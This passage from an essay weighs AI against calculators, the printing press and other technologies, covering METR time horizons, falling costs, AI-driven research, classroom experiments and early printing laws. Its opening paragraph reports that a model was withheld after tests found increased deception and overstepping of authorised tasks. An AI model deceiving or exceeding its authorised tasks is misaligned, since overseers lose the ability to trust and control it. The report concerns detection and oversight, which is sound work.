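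A case from September 2026 shows why the comparison with a toaster is weak, since nobody has to test whether a toaster will stay within its authorised tasks. Reuters reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. This doesn't prove that the model had aims of its own, since a system can overstep by misjudging what a request covers. The case also partly supports Andreessen, because people found the problem and held the model back.

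### Speed

"AI is moving fast" can refer to how quickly the best systems become more capable, how quickly a given capability becomes cheaper, or how quickly firms and households adopt AI. Adoption, or diffusion, is by far the slowest of the three, and Narayanan and Kapoor's case for calling AI a normal technology centres on this point.

The best-known measure of capability is the time horizon, which researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed in March 2025. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which the model succeeds on half of its attempts. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take people two hours, though it may finish them in minutes.

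Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

Suppose a legislature takes two years to turn a proposal into a law. If the time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would double about 6.7 times in those two years and grow by a factor of about 100. Legislators who began with 27-hour systems in mind would finish when systems could do 2,700-hour tasks, which is more than a year of full-time work for one person. The result is very sensitive to the doubling time. In a 2025 study, METR found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months over the previous six years. At that rate, it would double about 3.4 times in two years and grow by a factor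 of only about 11.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside study, tested how far these figures depend on METR's treatment of the human times as exact. Allowing for uncertainty in those times changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. A 10 percent change either way would put the two-year growth factor between 67 and 170. The horizons themselves are less certain, because an error as large as the typical spread between people's times would more than double them or cut them by more than half. The analysis also couldn't rule out that METR's stronger human testers did the harder tasks, which might change the doubling time.

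Multiplying the time horizon by the same amount can be a bigger step in difficulty at some task lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside the range from two to 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each multiplication of human time. This mainly casts doubt on how impressive some of the earlier growth was. It gives less reason to discount growth from 27 hours upwards, unless difficulty also levels off among tasks longer than those in the data.

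A more serious doubt is whether the trend holds outside tasks with checkable answers. Developers train models by rewarding correct solutions, which works best where a computer can check them. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress on other kinds of work might not have sped up as much. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes how METR tested models on some tasks that call for judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

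The gap may be even larger inside the AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons projected from benchmark scores with data on real work at OpenAI and Google. For tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the projections implied. The factor of 100 is therefore a reasonable guide to well-defined software tasks, but could be far too high for work in general.

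Cost has fallen even faster. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That price fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025 it cost about 30 cents a question to score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science, and less than 18 months later a newer model did as well for 0.04 cents. Roodman and Bye calculate that AI's price has fallen four times as fast as DNA sequencing's, six times as fast as computing's and 54 times as fast as electricity's did in the century before 1973. The last comparison implies that electricity became about 5 percent cheaper each year.

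If the price of a given level of AI performance falls 13-fold a year, it would fall 169-fold during a two-year legislative delay. Something that cost $10,000 to do with AI when the bill was introduced would cost about $60 when it became law. This matters especially for misuse, because almost anyone could then afford a capability that only a few organisations could afford before. But the decline slows over time, from a rate of 75-fold a year when a level of performance is first reached to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

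Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what people pay for AI in practice. In a comment on their article, Nils Lehr pointed out that AI companies have been selling at a loss with investors' money, so subsidies may explain some of the fall in price. Another reader noted that real work also requires retries, checking and a person to approve the result, and expected their cost to fall more slowly. Both objections are reasonable, but even a rate of decline much lower than 13-fold would be far above electricity's.

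AI's speed undermines a comparison with an earlier technology only if the earlier outcome depended on people having time to adapt. If governments made the earlier technology safe by studying accidents with one generation of equipment and writing rules for the next, then how quickly AI's capability and cost change matters greatly. How quickly AI spreads matters more if the outcome depended on how long firms took to reorganise.

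### Self-improvement

A technology improves itself when it contributes to the research that makes its next version better. This doesn't require a model to rewrite itself while running. Researchers at AI companies use existing models to write code, run experiments and produce training data for the next models. People disagree about whether this only speeds up research or makes it keep accelerating.

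Growth economists have a standard equation for research that builds on earlier research, which Charles Jones introduced in the 1990s:

dA/dt = c·A^φ·L^λ

Here A is the level of the technology and dA/dt is how fast it improves. L is the amount of research labour, and c is a constant that depends on the units. The exponent λ (lambda) shows how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is below 1, researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ (phi) shows how past progress affects new progress. It is positive if better technology makes research easier, and negative if research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out.

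Suppose first that L is fixed, as it roughly is when the number of researchers is constant. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, c·L^λ·A^(φ−1). If φ is below 1, this rate falls as A rises. The technology keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last, and only a growing number of researchers can keep the growth rate steady.

Now suppose that AI does the research, so that L = s·A, where s is a constant. The equation becomes dA/dt = c·s^λ·A^(φ+λ), and the growth rate is proportional to A^(φ+λ−1). If φ + λ is greater than 1, every improvement raises the growth rate, so growth is faster than exponential. If the sum is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if it is below 1, the growth rate still falls as A increases.

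The table shows an example in which φ is 0.5 and A, c and s all start at 1. In the first case, L is fixed at 1.

| Years | Fixed labour | Labour proportional to A, λ = 0.25 | Labour proportional to A, λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 4 | 5.1 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 9.4 | 256 |

With fixed labour, the first three doublings take about 10, 14 and 20 months. With labour proportional to A and λ at 0.75, they take about 7.6, 6.4 and 5.4 months, and A becomes infinite after four years. No real quantity can do that, so something the equation leaves out, such as a shortage of chips or energy, would have to slow growth before then. Feedback does not always lead to an explosion. In the middle case, AI does all the research, but progress is only moderately faster than with a fixed staff because φ + λ is 0.75.

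### Evidence from the AI companies

The equation's explosive case requires AI to supply research labour, not just better tools for human researchers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of this labour the company's model Claude supplies. It estimates that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. According to IT之家, AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of the work, but Claude did none of it fully autonomously.

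Anthropic drew up a list of about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records. Claude, the company's own product, then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and separate Claude models rated how far AI had automated it. The jump since February may look more sudden than it was, because many tasks could have moved from "collaborated" to "led" after fairly small improvements.

The 26 percent does not measure how much faster research goes. If Claude did that share of the work instantly and nothing else changed, research would take 74 percent of the original time, making it about 1.35 times as fast. Help with the remaining tasks could increase the speedup, while time spent checking Claude's work could reduce it.

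METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic trying to estimate the overall effect. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence was an index of many benchmark scores, which had been growing 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80 percent, but said this was very uncertain.

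Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed its early warning threshold for automated research.

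Even if METR's estimate is right, it doesn't show that growth is faster than exponential. If AI were only an excellent tool, research could still speed up once and then continue at the new rate. An explosion requires the rate to keep rising as the models improve, and one comparison between two periods can't show whether it will.

Google reported a different result in October. In two headings of its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), it states that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and that people remain involved although AI is automating some components. But on 29 November the Financial Times published an interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. According to Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026), he called self-improvement a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models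 and in how quickly the laboratory had released them.

The two statements are compatible. AI can greatly speed up coding without shortening the whole process if training runs and safety tests still take as long as before. Kavukcuoglu was also talking about a run of four models, three of which came out after the one assessed in the October report. The October finding deserves more weight as evidence about the rate of progress because it came from a formal assessment rather than an interview about new products, but it may already be out of date.

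### Earlier technologies that built their successors

Engineers have long used machines to make better machines. Nineteenth-century toolmakers used lathes to cut more accurate parts for new lathes, and chip designers depend on computers because nobody could arrange billions of transistors by hand. Self-improvement therefore does not set AI apart if it means only that a technology helps to build its successor.

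Chips are an especially useful example because economists have measured the research behind them. For decades the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, and the pace did not increase even though computers made the researchers more productive. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020) calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that each doubling had come to need more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

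Those figures give a rough estimate of φ. Transistor counts rose more than a million-fold over the period, while the labour needed to keep the growth rate steady rose 18-fold. If λ is 1, φ is about 0.8. Because this is below 1, the growth rate would have kept falling with a fixed number of researchers. But if computers had been able to replace the researchers, so that L grew in proportion to A, φ + λ would have been 1.8, well above the threshold for faster-than-exponential growth.

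The objection is correct about the past, but it doesn't settle the question for AI. Chips improved for half a century without an explosion while people supplied the research labour. That is weak evidence about a technology that supplies the labour itself, and nobody knows whether the returns to research effort in AI are like those in chips. At Anthropic, people still led nearly three-quarters of the work in August 2026, so AI was somewhere between a technology that people improve and one that improves itself.

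### Compute and experiments as the bottleneck

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and large tests need computing power. A million extra researchers might achieve little if they all had to wait for the same chips. This bottleneck is probably the best reason to doubt that automated research would lead to an intelligence explosion.

The equation can include this limit. Let K be the compute available for experiments, and replace L with L^α·K^(1−α), where α is the weight of labour in the combined research effort. If K is fixed and L grows in proportion to A, the exponent on A changes from φ + λ to φ + αλ. In the explosive column of the table, φ was 0.5 and λ was 0.75, so growth stays faster than exponential only if α is greater than two-thirds. If α is 0.4, the exponent is 0.8 and growth slows. In this formula, extra labour can still partly make up for a lack of compute. If each experiment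 needed fixed amounts of labour and compute, extra researchers would be useless once all the compute was in use.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers what METR's findings imply for this objection. He divides the feedback loop into three stages: better AI supplies more research labour, the labour adds to the total research effort, and the effort produces better AI. A shortage of compute can block the loop at the second stage. But Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed with the help of extra AI labour, even though the growth of compute had not accelerated. Davidson thinks this rules out the strictest bottleneck theories, according to which extra labour makes little difference unless compute also grows faster. He accepts that compute could still become the limit later. Some new methods might also work only in larger models, so researchers couldn't discover them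 without larger training runs.

He concludes that an explosion has become more likely but "still could go either way". He also expects that full automation of the research would make AI progress two to three times as fast, even if it did not keep accelerating. If the speed only doubled, so that time horizons doubled every 1.8 months instead of every 3.6, a two-year legislative delay would span about 13 doublings instead of 6.7, and time horizons would grow by a factor of 10,000 instead of 100.

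## Calculators: the claim that AI is one more tool

The pocket calculator is the simplest of the technologies that people compare with AI. The comparison dates from soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Romero (2023) collected examples from the following January. The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson said that ChatGPT would be "the calculator for writing", and Sam Altman said that people had "adapted to calculators and changed what we tested for in math class". In June 2023 Altman told students in Tokyo that ChatGPT was "sort of like a calculator for words" (The Japan Times, 2023). The Harvard Gazette's *Did student or ChatGPT write that paper?* (2024) reports that he used the phrase again at Harvard in May 2024 and called the old reaction to calculators overblown.

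Organisations that set exams have made the same comparison. The International Baccalaureate (IB) likened AI to spell checkers, translation software and calculators in its *Statement from the IB about ChatGPT and artificial intelligence*, which announced that the IB would not ban AI. Its head of assessment principles went further in *Why ChatGPT is an opportunity for schools*: "We should not think of this extraordinary new technology as a threat." The College Board, which runs the SAT admissions test in the United States, introduced its discussion of ChatGPT by recalling the "Great Calculator Panic of the 1980s and '90s".

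As an argument by analogy, the reassurance runs like this:

1. When calculators reached classrooms, people feared that students would lose basic skills.
2. Students kept those skills.
3. AI resembles a calculator, because it is a tool that does part of a student's work.
4. Therefore the fear that AI will damage students' skills is misplaced.

Speakers sometimes stretch the conclusion to cover fears about AI in general. Either way, the argument depends on the second line, a claim about what happened in schools.

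### What happened in schools

The dispute over calculators in schools lasted longer than the word "panic" suggests. The National Council of Teachers of Mathematics recommended in April 1980 that schools take full advantage of calculators, but *Using Calculators in Pre-College Education* (Suydam, 1981) still reported resistance a year later. In April 1986 teachers protested at the council's meeting with signs reading "The Button's Nothin' Till the Brain's Trained" (Education Week, 1986). Their leader, the textbook publisher John Saxon, thought calculators could weaken young children's mathematics education. Two years later the heads of the state school systems spent more time arguing about calculators than about anything else at their annual meeting, according to *Using Calculators in Math Courses Doesn't Add Up, Some Chiefs Say* (Mathis, 1988).

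Neither side won outright. The council's 1986 policy called for calculators at all levels, but also said teachers should spend the time saved on understanding and problem-solving. Students kept their arithmetic skills partly because schools took the fear of losing them seriously. Schools that welcomed calculators still taught arithmetic by hand. The Los Angeles Times' *Educators Adding Up Benefits of Calculators* describes one elementary school that held a weekly speed test in the basic operations, with prizes.

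In a 1986 meta-analysis, Hembree and Dessart combined the results of 79 classroom studies of calculators. They found that using calculators alongside ordinary teaching improved the average student's pencil-and-paper skills in every grade except the fourth, where sustained use seemed to hinder them. Aimee Ellington reviewed the evidence again in her dissertation, *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes* (2000), and in a 2003 article covering 54 studies. In the article, she found small improvements in calculation and problem-solving when calculators were part of both teaching and testing. When students took tests without calculators, the results were mixed, but calculators did not hinder the development of their skills.

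Ellington's first finding is less reassuring than it looks, because students would be expected to calculate better with a calculator in the exam. The second finding is more relevant to Saxon's fear, which was about what students could do without one. The base premise therefore holds with qualifications, since calculators did no general harm to unaided skills in classes that also taught those skills, with some doubt about nine-year-olds. These studies can't show what would have happened to children who did all their arithmetic on a calculator and had no other teaching.

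### What AI shares with the calculator

The good outcome plausibly depended on four things: calculators did only one part of the work, their answers were reliable, students could check them easily, and schools kept teaching the underlying skill.

Suppose a car uses 9 litres of petrol to travel 150 kilometres, and a student has to work out how much it will use over 400. With a calculator, the student still has to see that 9 must be divided by 150 and multiplied by 400. But a student who pastes the question into a chatbot can copy out the answer, 24 litres, with all the working. The council's plan for calculators depended on students spending the time they saved on the reasoning that the machine couldn't do, and AI can do that reasoning too. If calculators protected learning because they could only do the arithmetic, this is a critical difference between them and AI.

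The gap in reliability between chatbots and calculators matters less than it did in 2023. Chatbots then made frequent mistakes in school mathematics. The leading models now rarely do, though they can still get facts and sources wrong in an essay. But much of what students ask of AI is still harder to check than a calculation. The student with the petrol problem can see that 400 is a little less than three times 150, so the answer should be a little under 27. There is no similar shortcut for checking an essay on the causes of the First World War, and a student who knew enough to check it properly would hardly need the chatbot to write it.

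Schools can choose whether to keep teaching the underlying skill, with AI as with calculators. Many have not yet decided how students may use AI. *Schools Should Judge AI by What Students Can Explain Without It* (Menard, 2026) cites a June 2026 poll of 545 American teachers in which only a third said their school had a formal AI policy.

Lodge, Yang and colleagues conclude in *It's not like a calculator* that calculators are not a suitable model for how students will use generative AI. That seems right as a default, but practically every calculator was both narrow and accurate, so their history can't show which of the four features was critical, and experiments with AI are a better guide.

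### Experiments on AI and learning

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment, an early one with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked through practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely matched one they had practised.

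The researchers divided the classes into three groups, which differed only in the help available during practice. One group had textbooks and notes. Another used GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT that ran on GPT-4. The third used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model. The researchers gave GPT Tutor the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructed it to offer hints without giving away the answer.

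The table gives scores out of 100. The scores for the two AI groups are the textbook group's average plus the estimated effect of the AI.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48 percent and lowered exam scores by 17 percent. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127 percent and had no detectable effect on exam scores, so its safeguards largely removed the harm without producing a gain. In the calculator studies, by contrast, students generally showed no loss of skill when the tool was taken away.

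The working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* attributes the harm mainly to students using the chatbot as a "crutch", rather than to GPT-4's mistakes. GPT Base did make many mistakes. When the researchers gave it students' most common message, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of 57 practice problems, it was right only 51 percent of the time. But where it was prone to errors of logic, students did much worse on the practice problem and hardly any worse on the matching exam problem. A more accurate chatbot would be easier to use as a crutch. Students who had used GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those who had used GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam than they had.

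An exam at the end of the same session can't show what students remember months later. For longer-term evidence, *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) uses ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform with more than four million students a year. It compares word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require the student to manipulate a graph on the screen. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time spent on word problems relative to graph problems fell by 27 percent among college students and 31 percent among high-school students, but did not detectably change among fifth-graders. Students also sped up on word problems in placement tests, but only when unsupervised.

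Under supervision, the odds of a correct answer on word problems fell by 25 percent relative to graph problems. A student who once had a 60 percent chance of getting a problem right would now have about a 53 percent chance. This result is less certain than the findings on study time. It rests on about 6,700 answers, and the margin of error runs from a 2 percent to a 44 percent fall in the odds. The researchers also couldn't see who had used AI, and the test results came from a separate set of data from the study times.

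Other trials have found that students learn more with AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it, with a randomly chosen group allowed to use AI. On an unaided test immediately afterwards, the students who had access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 percent. A week later the lead was 3.9 points, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other studies and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations, roughly enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 58th.

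The time limit probably explains much of the difference from the ALEKS results. Most of the undergraduates used the full 35 minutes whether or not they had AI, and those with AI spent less of that time writing and more reading and searching. Students doing homework can stop as soon as they have an answer. Contractor and Reyes do not conclude that widespread use of AI will raise learning overall.

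How students use the chatbot matters too. In the same trial, students who had AI do the work for them handed in much better essays than the control group, but their advantage had disappeared a week later when they wrote without it. That comparison is weak because students chose how to use AI and this group probably had only six or seven members. Stronger evidence comes from six experiments, including the Turkish one, in which researchers steered some students towards using AI to learn rather than to get answers. In four of the six, those students did better on later tests. The problem extends beyond schools. Contractor and Reyes cite a study in which software developers who learned a new programming library with AI's help scored substantially worse on a later test taken without it.

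AI can also teach, which a calculator cannot. In *StudentBench* (2026), AI tutors produced learning gains equivalent to those from human tutors on material for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) tested AI support with more than 6,000 middle-school students and found more modest results. The AI helped students recover from mistakes, but the gains a week later were only marginally significant and were mostly on material the students had practised. A critic who lists only the harmful differences between AI and calculators leaves out this benefit.

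Safeguards like GPT Tutor's work only while students keep using the tools that have them. Walker and Vorvoreanu (2025), in a review for Microsoft, recommend limiting copy-and-paste and helping students see when they overestimate their progress. OpenAI's *New ways to learn math and science in ChatGPT* describes a "study mode" that takes students through problems step by step. But a student who finds the hints tiresome can open an ordinary chatbot in another tab and have it write an essay, which no calculator could do.

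### Smartphones as a counter-analogy

Some officials prefer a less comforting comparison, to smartphones. Ian Bauckham, who heads England's exams regulator, warned in October 2026 against "undiscriminating use of AI" in schools and said that unlimited access to smartphones had harmed young people, according to Tes' *Ofqual chief warns against 'undiscriminating' AI use in schools* (2026). A month later, Tes reported, the minister Paul Waugh said in answer to a Conservative question that AI chatbots should not be used in schools at all.

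Bauckham's comparison needs a prior association as much as Altman's does. If smartphones harmed children by distracting them or exposing them to social media, we can learn little from that about a chatbot that does their homework. The comparison is more useful if the harm came from giving children a powerful product before adults had agreed on limits. The ALEKS results are more direct support for his worry about students outsourcing their thinking than any evidence about phones.

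### "Just a tool"

Even a sound argument from calculators would show only that students can keep their skills. It wouldn't show whether criminals will use AI to commit fraud, or whether operators can stop a system that is pursuing the wrong aim. Calculators posed neither risk because they did only arithmetic, and AI is not limited in that way. Nobody could use a calculator to search a hospital's network for weaknesses, and nobody had to work out how to regain control of one, so society didn't learn to manage these dangers from calculators.

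Remarks like Christina Montgomery's at the 2023 Senate hearing seem to rest on the idea that tools do what their users want, so only the users need rules. The gap in this argument is easy to miss because "tool" can mean either something that people make and use for a purpose or something whose effects stay under the user's control. AI is a tool in the first sense, but so is dynamite, and governments check who is buying dynamite before anyone misuses it. The conclusion that only users need rules depends on the second sense, which has to be established for each system. That is easier for a chatbot whose answers a person reads before acting on them than for an agent that chooses its own steps.

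Calling AI a tool can still correct the opposite mistake of treating it like a person. In *The Mirror and the Black Box*, Mishra and Henriksen (2026) arrange metaphors for AI on a scale from "calculator for words" to oracles and overlords. They argue that fluent, friendly language leads people to credit chatbots with understanding and concern, and so to trust them too much. Someone who confides in a chatbot as a friend may benefit from a reminder that it is a machine. However, Mishra and Henriksen note that purely mechanical metaphors hide AI's emergent capabilities and its ability to produce surprising outputs, and anyone assessing its dangers needs to know about those.

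### Only for the classroom

Defenders of the comparison can fairly reply that they were talking about education and should not be faulted for ignoring cyberattacks. Altman's remarks in Tokyo support this reply. He said that how students are taught and evaluated would have to change, and that take-home essays would probably never be quite the same. On this reading, the lesson of the calculator is that schools should adapt. Ellington's results support that lesson, since students gained most clearly when calculators were part of both lessons and tests.

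This reply does not apply to everyone who compares AI to calculators. The International Baccalaureate's head of assessment used the comparison to argue that AI is no threat, and at Harvard Altman extended it from homework to productivity in general. Adapting to AI will also take schools more work than adapting to calculators did. In the 1980s a school could maintain students' arithmetic by putting the calculators away for a weekly speed test. A chatbot can do the reading, the reasoning and the writing, so teachers who want to protect those skills will have to set aside far more time for students to work without it.

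## The printing press: spreading knowledge and upsetting authority

Around 1450, Johannes Gutenberg set up Europe's first press with movable metal type in Mainz, Germany, and over the next fifty years the price of books fell by two-thirds. People draw opposite lessons for AI from what followed. Some argue that printing spread knowledge despite the kings and bishops who tried to control it, so governments should leave AI alone. Altman and Hawley both touched on this view at the Senate hearing. Others argue that printing fed a century of religious conflict, so governments should expect upheaval from AI and prepare for it.

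The best-known grim account of the printing press is probably the historian Yuval Noah Harari's. According to Wink's *Information has no essential link to truth* (2025), Harari argues in *Nexus* that the press contributed to both the Scientific Revolution and an explosion of witch hunts. He points out that Copernicus's 1543 book on planetary motion sold far fewer copies than *The Hammer of Witches*, a manual for witch-hunters. But sales are a poor guide to influence, since astronomy could change even if only a few astronomers read Copernicus. Researchers have better evidence on both the benefits and the harms.

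### What cities gained

A press could produce about 3,600 pages a day, against 40 for a skilled copyist. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) recounts that the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein thought the uniformity of printed copies mattered more than this speed, because scholars in different places could build on the same text without each copyist adding new errors. Another historian, Adrian Johns, replied in 1998 that this print culture depended on licensing systems, copyright law and distribution networks, which took decades to emerge. If Johns is right, some of the rules on printing helped to produce the benefits that, in the hopeful argument, came from overcoming rules.

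Economists had looked for the effects of printing in figures for national productivity and income, and found none. Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, looked at cities instead. He used population growth as a sign of prosperity because deaths outnumbered births in cities of the time, so they grew only by attracting migrants. Between 1500 and 1600, the 135 cities in his data that had a press by 1500 grew about 20 percentage points more than the 319 that did not. The cities with presses had shown no clear advantage in the century before. The gap was about the same after Dittmar allowed for other influences on growth, such as ports, rivers, universities and political institutions.

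Printers might have chosen cities that were about to boom, so Dittmar compared cities by their distance from Mainz. The method of casting type was a trade secret, and most of the men who knew it had trained with Gutenberg, his partners or their former apprentices. Cities near Mainz therefore tended to get presses early for reasons unrelated to their prospects. They did not grow significantly faster than distant cities before 1500, but they did afterwards. Comparing cities in this way raises the estimated advantage to 78 percentage points, though the margin of error runs from almost no effect to one that would triple a city's size. Dittmar repeated the comparison with distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg, and found no significant effect for any of them.

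Almost all the gain from having a printing press went to port cities. In other cities with presses, the advantage was small and could have been due to chance. Printers produced hundreds of textbooks and manuals on commercial arithmetic, exchange rates and bookkeeping, which were most useful to merchants in long-distance trade. Much of the benefit stayed near the presses because books were expensive to move. Transport and insurance for 21 books sent from Lyon to Medina del Campo in Spain cost as much as a skilled craftsman earned in 30 days. AI companies can offer a model almost everywhere at once, so there may be no equivalent of a city that gained from having its own presses.

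This is good evidence that printing was useful, but it provides little evidence about the effects of censorship, because Dittmar compared cities with and without presses, not free presses with censored ones. Governments, churches and guilds hardly restricted printers in the years when these presses opened. England's early print cities, which in practice means London, roughly tripled in population during the sixteenth century while the Crown tightened its control of printing. London was also the capital and a major port, so its growth doesn't show that censorship was harmless. But that growth does make it hard to argue that printing could bring prosperity only where the authorities left it alone.

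### Witch trials and religious war

Heinrich Kramer, a Dominican inquisitor, wrote *Malleus Maleficarum* (*The Hammer of Witches*). The book argued that witches were conspiring with the devil and gave practical instructions for investigating and convicting them. Printers had issued 28 editions by 1650, at a time when most books had only one. Between 1450 and 1750, European courts prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about half of them.

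Sociologists have used records from 553 cities in and around the Holy Roman Empire to test whether the manual helped spread the trials. About a quarter of these cities held a trial. A city's odds of holding its first trial in a given year were 30 percent higher when printers had issued about three editions in the previous ten years instead of one. A one-in-a-thousand chance, for example, would rise to about 1.3 in a thousand. Trials in neighbouring cities and trade links with well-connected cities also raised the odds. Unusual weather, which historians have often blamed for witch hunts because it ruined harvests, made no detectable difference.

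The evidence about the manual is weaker than the evidence about city growth. Cities near those that printed the manual were no more likely to hold trials than distant ones. The result therefore depends on timing alone, and anything else that rose and fell with the number of editions could have produced it. Printers may also have been responding to an existing demand for persecution, although only five of the nine cities that printed the manual held any trials.

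Local government seems to have mattered more. Members of the Hanseatic League, an alliance of trading cities run by merchants, had 82 percent lower odds of a first trial than other cities. Free and imperial cities, which largely governed themselves, had nearly six times the odds of a first trial that other cities had. These are correlations as well, but they suggest that the effect of a dangerous book depended heavily on who ran the courts. Witch trials eventually died out even as printing kept growing, and part of the reason was that higher courts began to insist on better evidence.

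Printing played a clearer part in the Reformation. Martin Luther's attacks on the Catholic Church, which began in 1517, made him the first best-selling author, and the historians Dittmar cites doubt that his movement could have spread without the press. But in Bohemia, the followers of the preacher Jan Hus had fought off several crusades in the 1420s and early 1430s, before Gutenberg opened his workshop. Religious wars could therefore start without the press, which more plausibly made such revolts larger and harder to contain. Dittmar suggests that religious wars may have cancelled out some of printing's economic benefits. During the Thirty Years War of 1618 to 1648, the output of German presses fell by about 80 percent.

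Both lessons start from something true but leave out the people who decided what to do with printed books. Merchants still had to use the arithmetic, and magistrates still had to open the trials.

### How England controlled its presses

William Caxton set up England's first press at Westminster in 1476. The main changes in the law over the next two centuries were these:

| Year | Change | Years since Caxton's press |
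|---|---|---|
| 1484 | Parliament exempts foreign printers and booksellers from new limits on foreign traders | 8 |
| 1538 | Henry VIII requires a licence for printing books in English | 62 |
| 1557 | Mary I grants the Stationers' Company its charter | 81 |
| 1586 | The royal court of Star Chamber confines printing to London, Oxford and Cambridge | 110 |
| 1662 | Parliament passes a temporary Licensing Act | 186 |
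| 1695 | Parliament lets licensing lapse | 219 |
| 1710 | The Statute of Anne, the first copyright law, comes into force | 234 |

At first, the Crown punished people for forbidden books only after publication. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that traditional punishments, such as burning at the stake, could not cope with the amount of material presses produced. English law therefore added licensing, which let officials stop a book before anyone read it.

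The Crown relied on printers and booksellers to enforce licensing. Under the charter of 1557, almost nobody outside the Stationers' Company could print, and its officers could search workshops and seize illegal books. A member who entered a title in the company's register obtained the sole right to publish it, with no time limit. This arrangement gave the Crown cheap policing and protected the company's leading members from competitors, since an officer looking for a heretical pamphlet could also seize a pirated edition of a member's almanac.

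Licensing outlasted the government that created it. In 1641 Parliament abolished the Star Chamber, which had enforced licensing, but two years later it reintroduced licensing to control its own critics. John Milton defended unlicensed printing in *Areopagitica*, but he did not persuade Parliament to repeal the new rules.

Licensing ended mostly for practical reasons. The 1662 act was temporary, and in 1695 the House of Commons refused to renew it. The Commons complained about the Stationers' monopoly, the searches of houses and the delays to imported books at the port of London. It did not argue that people had a right to print what they liked. Printers soon set up in provincial towns, and London had a daily newspaper by 1702. The government could still prosecute authors and printers for seditious libel.

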